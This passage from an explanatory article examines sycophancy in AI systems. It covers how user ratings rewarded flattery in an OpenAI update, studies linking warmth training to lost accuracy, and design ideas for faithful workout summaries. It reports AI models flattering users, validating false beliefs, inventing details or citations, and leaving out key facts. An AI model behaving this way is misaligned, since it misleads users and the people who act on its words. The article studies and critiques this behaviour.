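Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, and their ratings and behaviour suggested they liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went with the users' response. It had therefore used the same kind of signal to train the model and to judge it. If users' ratings favoured flattery during training, a trial that relied on ratings was unlikely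 to reveal the problem.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed the thumbs-up data and kept the other changes, so how much that data contributed to the sycophancy is unknown. The episode is better evidence that users' ratings can look good while a model becomes too sycophantic.

### Ratings in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study, compared users' ratings with signs of harm on a much larger scale. It used automated classifiers to look for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations sampled carried a severe risk of distorted beliefs. Where beliefs were at risk, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare.

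The team then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. But ratings were far below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or judgement. Some of these users had sent messages drafted by Claude and regretted it, making comments such as "I should have listened to my own intuition".

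People may mark a harmful conversation down only once they recognise the harm. However, the method produces part of this pattern, because the classifiers often identified the last group by expressions of regret in the same conversation, and someone who has just complained about the advice is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up.

The ratings also covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People chose whether to leave a rating, so those who did may not resemble other users. Differences in subject matter are less likely to explain the high ratings, since Sharma, McCain and colleagues found consistent patterns across all subjects.

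Anthropic's reward model did not simply reproduce the pattern in these ratings. The team generated 360 prompts designed to draw out replies that could distort users' judgement, and sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then selected replies with a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Stronger selection had little effect on the rate of risky replies. The reward model didn't strongly favour such replies, as the raw ratings might have suggested it would, but it did little to prevent them.

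### Is a quick rating what users want?

A thumbs-up records how someone feels about a reply at the time, which may differ from what they would want after thinking about it. If so, the problem is more that developers treat a quick click as a considered preference than that people want flattery.

The regret of some Claude users supports this view, as does some Strava users' fatigue with constant praise. But the appeal of the sycophantic chatbot that Ibrahim and colleagues studied did not fade over three weeks, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have a lasting wish to defer to AI.

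After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Measuring satisfaction later helps with praise that users tire of, but it helps with a false statement only if the user finds out. Dana might give "Continuous run" a poor rating after her calf flares up again, but a reader who never discovers the mistake could stay satisfied indefinitely.

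### What developers measure now

Developers can also test for sycophancy directly. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an automated check of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their lives. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they didn't.

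Anthropic then created artificial conversations about relationships with the kinds of pressure that had led to these failures. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles, so the grades did not depend on whether a user was pleased. In a later test, Anthropic had new models continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. On relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too. Anthropic says it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data, because much else changed between the models.

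An AI judge can reward agreement too. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness rewarded replies to users that "validate their views", and those for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. The researchers then trained a small Llama model on rules for 20 values they had selected as likely to cause sycophancy. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% after training on rules that favoured the opposite values. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values, but it was small, and randomly chosen values gave mixed results.

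The same study found a larger effect without any training. Placing a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before that user's question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. The questions were designed to invite agreement, and none involved a summary. Still, a fitness app that gives a model the runner's history and goals supplies a similar profile, so some flattery could arise this way even if ratings played no part.

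Reducing sycophancy can make a model less pleasant to use. In tests from November 2025, Anthropic had its models continue older conversations in which Claude might already have been sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time, and the larger Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the time. The company had trained Haiku to push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus. But Opus did very well on another test, which used simulated conversations, so a single score is a poor guide to how sycophantic a model is. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, meaning excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising ones.

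OpenAI said in May 2025 that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if user trials looked good. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on an August update to ChatGPT, includes results on emotional reliance and factual errors but has no separate section on sycophancy. The company may run sycophancy tests without publishing the results there. In the report, GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rate on difficult prompts is roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's, but a model can get its facts right and still praise too much.

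Independent evidence on the trend is less encouraging than Anthropic's. According to Gubailovsky's Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, Stanford researchers tracked how the known weaknesses of language models changed over the years. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. Three weaknesses grew worse, including the tendency to agree with the user. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's results, which compare the company's own models on its own tests.

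## How can a summary be both accurate and welcome?

Anthropic thinks the gap in course correction between Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 reflects a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. A single text can easily be both warm and accurate, but it is less clear whether a model can learn to write warmly in general without making more mistakes.

### Does training for warmth cost accuracy?

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026; preprint 2025), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style, telling it to keep the meaning and facts. They trained the five models on the warmer replies, then asked the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy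 theories.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and about 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which includes these two increases but not the average.

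The researchers also checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop by the smallest model, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but there was still an increase of 6.99 points after allowing for length. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These cold versions were about as accurate as the originals, and sometimes more accurate.

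The training replies were supposed to be both warm and correct, so the models probably didn't learn the errors from false statements in the training text, though the researchers checked only 50 of the rewritten messages. One possible reason for the errors is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and models learn both habits. The training may also have encouraged agreement directly, because the researchers counted "validating language" as part of warmth.

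In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that the training conversations themselves caused much of the loss in accuracy. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with warmer replies and once with the replies unchanged. Their Llama model lost 9 points on the misconception questions with either set of replies. In mathematics, it lost 14 points with the unchanged replies and gained 2 with the warmer ones.

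This doesn't explain why the cold models in the earlier study stayed accurate. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations, and the cold test covered only larger models, so either difference could be the reason.

Warm training did much less harm when Shi and colleagues switched to 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks. Llama and a DeepSeek model kept their scores on trivia and misconceptions, and a Qwen model lost 2 or 3 points. But all three did worse on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it states elsewhere. Llama's honesty score fell from 50% to 27%. It fell only to 42% when the training matched the tone to the task, for example direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. Neither approach reduced sycophancy much, and every version still gave the sycophantic answer in at least 90% of test cases.

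Researchers can also adjust a model's internal activity while it writes. They find a direction in that activity that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, then push the model along it or away from it. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, did this with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Pushing against sycophancy lowered its sycophancy score from 85 to 46, but its warmth score also fell, from 61.5 to 26.5. When they mathematically separated the two directions and also pushed towards warmth, the model scored 43 for warmth and 51.5 for sycophancy. The link between the two traits could therefore be partly removed, at least in this model.

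OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025 after users complained that it was cold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, the company said the model would use phrases like "good question" and "great start" more often, and that internal tests showed no increase in flattery. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* noted that OpenAI didn't explain how praising what users write differs from sycophancy. The same objection applies to workout summaries, where "great start" judges the run while "welcome back" only greets the user.

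All these tests used questions or conversations, not summaries of a supplied record. An app may not need a specially trained warm model. It could produce a faithful summary first, have a model change only the tone, and compare the result with the record before showing it. Cheng and colleagues used the tone-changing step to prepare friendly replies for their experiments on quarrels, but the whole procedure is untested for workout summaries.

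### Letting readers check the text

Even a careful procedure will let some errors through, so readers need a way to find them. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested coloured underlines that showed how closely a quotation matched its source. Green meant a strong match, yellow a partial one and red a weak one. Clicking a quotation opened the source at the relevant passage.

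Twenty-six creative professionals used an AI assistant to develop climate stories, for 20 minutes with underlined quotations and 20 minutes without. Both versions had numbered citations that opened the source documents. Average trust was 5.11 out of 7 with the underlines and 4.58 without. With the underlines, people also hovered over citations or underlined quotations about six times as often, an average of 21.35 times compared with 3.46.

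That sixfold rise is weaker evidence of checking than it looks. Almost 95% of these movements were over the coloured quotations, which were plain text in the other version, so people had far more to point at. They opened an average of 2.58 sources instead of 1.77, though the difference could be due to chance. But each doubtful quotation drew more attention than each green one, which suggests the colours directed people to the right places. Checking didn't feel any easier, and there were weak signs that people felt more overloaded with information.

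The researchers reviewed all 84 quotations with yellow or red warnings and found that 79 were wrong, including 37 that the model had made up. They didn't measure whether participants noticed the errors, so it's unclear whether the higher trust was deserved.

Colours like these would flag Dana's invented rain, because nothing in the watch data matches it, but not the missing walking breaks. The sentence "You covered 5 km in 41:20" matches the record exactly and would get a green line, which might make her physiotherapist even less likely to suspect an omission.

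An app could also remove doubtful claims instead of marking them. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) compared several ways of doing this in a study of 148 employees of their company. Participants imagined being journalists and read AI-written biographies of people they hardly knew. On average, 43% of the claims in the original biographies were wrong. They then judged whether a further statement about each person was correct, and could click through to Wikipedia to check.

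| Treatment of the biography | Trust in the AI (1–5) | Correct judgements | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| Highlighted false statements | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| Highlighted true statements | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| Removed false statements | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| Made false statements vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

Removing or blurring the false statements raised trust compared with all three other treatments. Both also led to better judgements than highlighting the false statements, though not reliably better than leaving the text unchanged. The differences in how often people opened Wikipedia could be due to chance.

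People in the last two groups never saw the false statements, so their better scores mean the AI misled them less, not that they became better at spotting errors. The experiment also tested hiding under ideal conditions, because human annotators had already labelled the facts and the researchers corrected the vague versions by hand. A real app would sometimes remove something true or leave something false, and readers would have no highlighting to warn them.

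For a personal summary, deleting an unsupported claim seems safer than making it vague. An app could change "you thought about turning back at the third kilometre" to "you pushed through some difficult moments". The second version is harder to disprove only because it is a Barnum statement, general enough to fit almost anyone. Deleting the sentence would lose nothing the watch recorded.

### Giving the person a say

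If Dana can edit the summary, she can make it more accurate by adding facts her watch didn't record, such as that she walked for two minutes because she met a neighbour. But she could also delete the breaks out of embarrassment, so an app that allows editing should keep the original measurements beside the text.

Neither the *StorySage* study nor the one on reframed stories isolated the effect of editing. Yang and colleagues recommend letting users write reframed stories with the AI and adjust them to suit themselves, but they didn't test such a tool.

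Choosing between phrasings has had even less testing. Goel and colleagues built a prototype that offered a choice of versions and tones, but they didn't ask for ratings. According to The Decoder's report on GPT-5, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised users a way to adjust ChatGPT's style. This shows that OpenAI saw a demand for the option, but it doesn't show that people are happier with text they have adjusted. The effect on Dana would depend on what the options changed. Choosing between a cheerful and a plain voice is harmless, but if only the plain version mentions the walking breaks, she would miss that fact by choosing the cheerful one.

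Some people may also not want a summary at all. Strava's users could switch off the AI's comments, but Shalawadi and colleagues didn't compare this with a version that stayed hidden until the user asked for it. That comparison would be simple to run and would show how many people want a summary, which satisfaction ratings from existing readers can't show.

### When someone asks for embellishment

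Suppose Dana asks an AI to retell her run as a Norse saga to amuse her running club. A faithful summary would be a poor response because she wants embellishment, and it will deceive no one. She knows that details such as a storm or a sea monster are invented, and nobody in the club will base training decisions on them. The same goes for a comic birthday poem or a bedtime story in which a child defeats a dragon.

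Invention may also help people think about their lives. *The House with a Million Windows* (Kommers, Hemment and colleagues, 2026) describes a piece of interactive fiction based on this idea. The user tells a character about something that still troubles them, reads openly fictional AI versions of it in different literary styles, and then retells the story in their own words. The researchers offer the AI versions as ways of looking at the experience, not as drafts to accept. They also point out that literary fiction often dwells on what went wrong instead of pushing towards a happy ending, so this kind of embellishment doesn't have to flatter. It might have suited the woman who missed the "jagged parts" when her story was reframed.

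After using the system once, forty people reported a stronger narrative identity, the sense of self that people get from their life story. The researchers compared the same people before and after, so telling the story twice could account for some of the change. Kommers and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people felt that their lives had more meaning after retelling them as a "hero's journey". Those participants wrote the new versions themselves in response to fixed prompts, which suggests that retelling can help even without AI-written text.

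Embellishment is harder to defend when the text reaches people who didn't ask for it. Renze had requested personal anecdotes for her gift book, so in a sense the models did what she asked. But it took a long audit to establish which scenes had any support, and a grandchild who inherited such a book could not tell the real scenes from the invented ones.

Obvious invention is therefore safer than subtle invention. A physiotherapist will recognise a sea monster as fiction, but might copy an invented detail such as "the calf started to tighten at the third kilometre" into a patient's notes. If someone wants a realistic embellished account, the text itself should include a note that it is partly fiction, because a notice in the app will be lost when somebody copies or prints the story. Keeping a faithful version with it would let later readers check it. Neither precaution would justify embellishing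 an account meant for a doctor or employer, who needs to act on the facts.

### A better summary for Dana

Most people who finish a run haven't asked for a saga. A summary can still acknowledge what Dana did:

> Welcome back, Dana! This was your first run in seven weeks, and you covered the full 5 km. It took 41:20, including two walking breaks of two minutes each, and your last kilometre was eight seconds quicker than your fourth. How did your calf feel?

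The summary encourages her with real facts, such as her return after seven weeks and the distance she covered, without calling the run superb. It includes a question about the calf instead of an invented answer, and the question also gives her some of the attention that isolated Strava users valued.

The revised summary leaves out one fact from the original faithful version, that the runner was about ten minutes slower than before her injury. That comparison could go behind a button like Strava's "Say More", because leaving it out doesn't change the meaning of the rest. The summary still has to mention the walking breaks, since the rest would mean something different without them.

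To find out whether such a summary works, the app should ask separately whether Dana liked it and whether it was true. These invented answers show why:

| Summary | Did you like it? | Is it true? | Is anything important missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and faithful | Yes | Yes | No |
| With the invented rain | Yes | No | No |
| Without the walking breaks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A single thumbs-up would make all three look equally good, so a developer who trained on it would have no reason to prefer the first. Asking about truth exposes the error about the rain, but only the last question exposes the missing breaks. The order of the questions can also affect the answers, as it did in the 1987 experiment on praise, so an app should vary the order between users.

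Dana's answers can still be wrong, especially about details she never noticed. The app can check times, distances and breaks against the watch data, and ask her only about the weather, the calf and what she was thinking.
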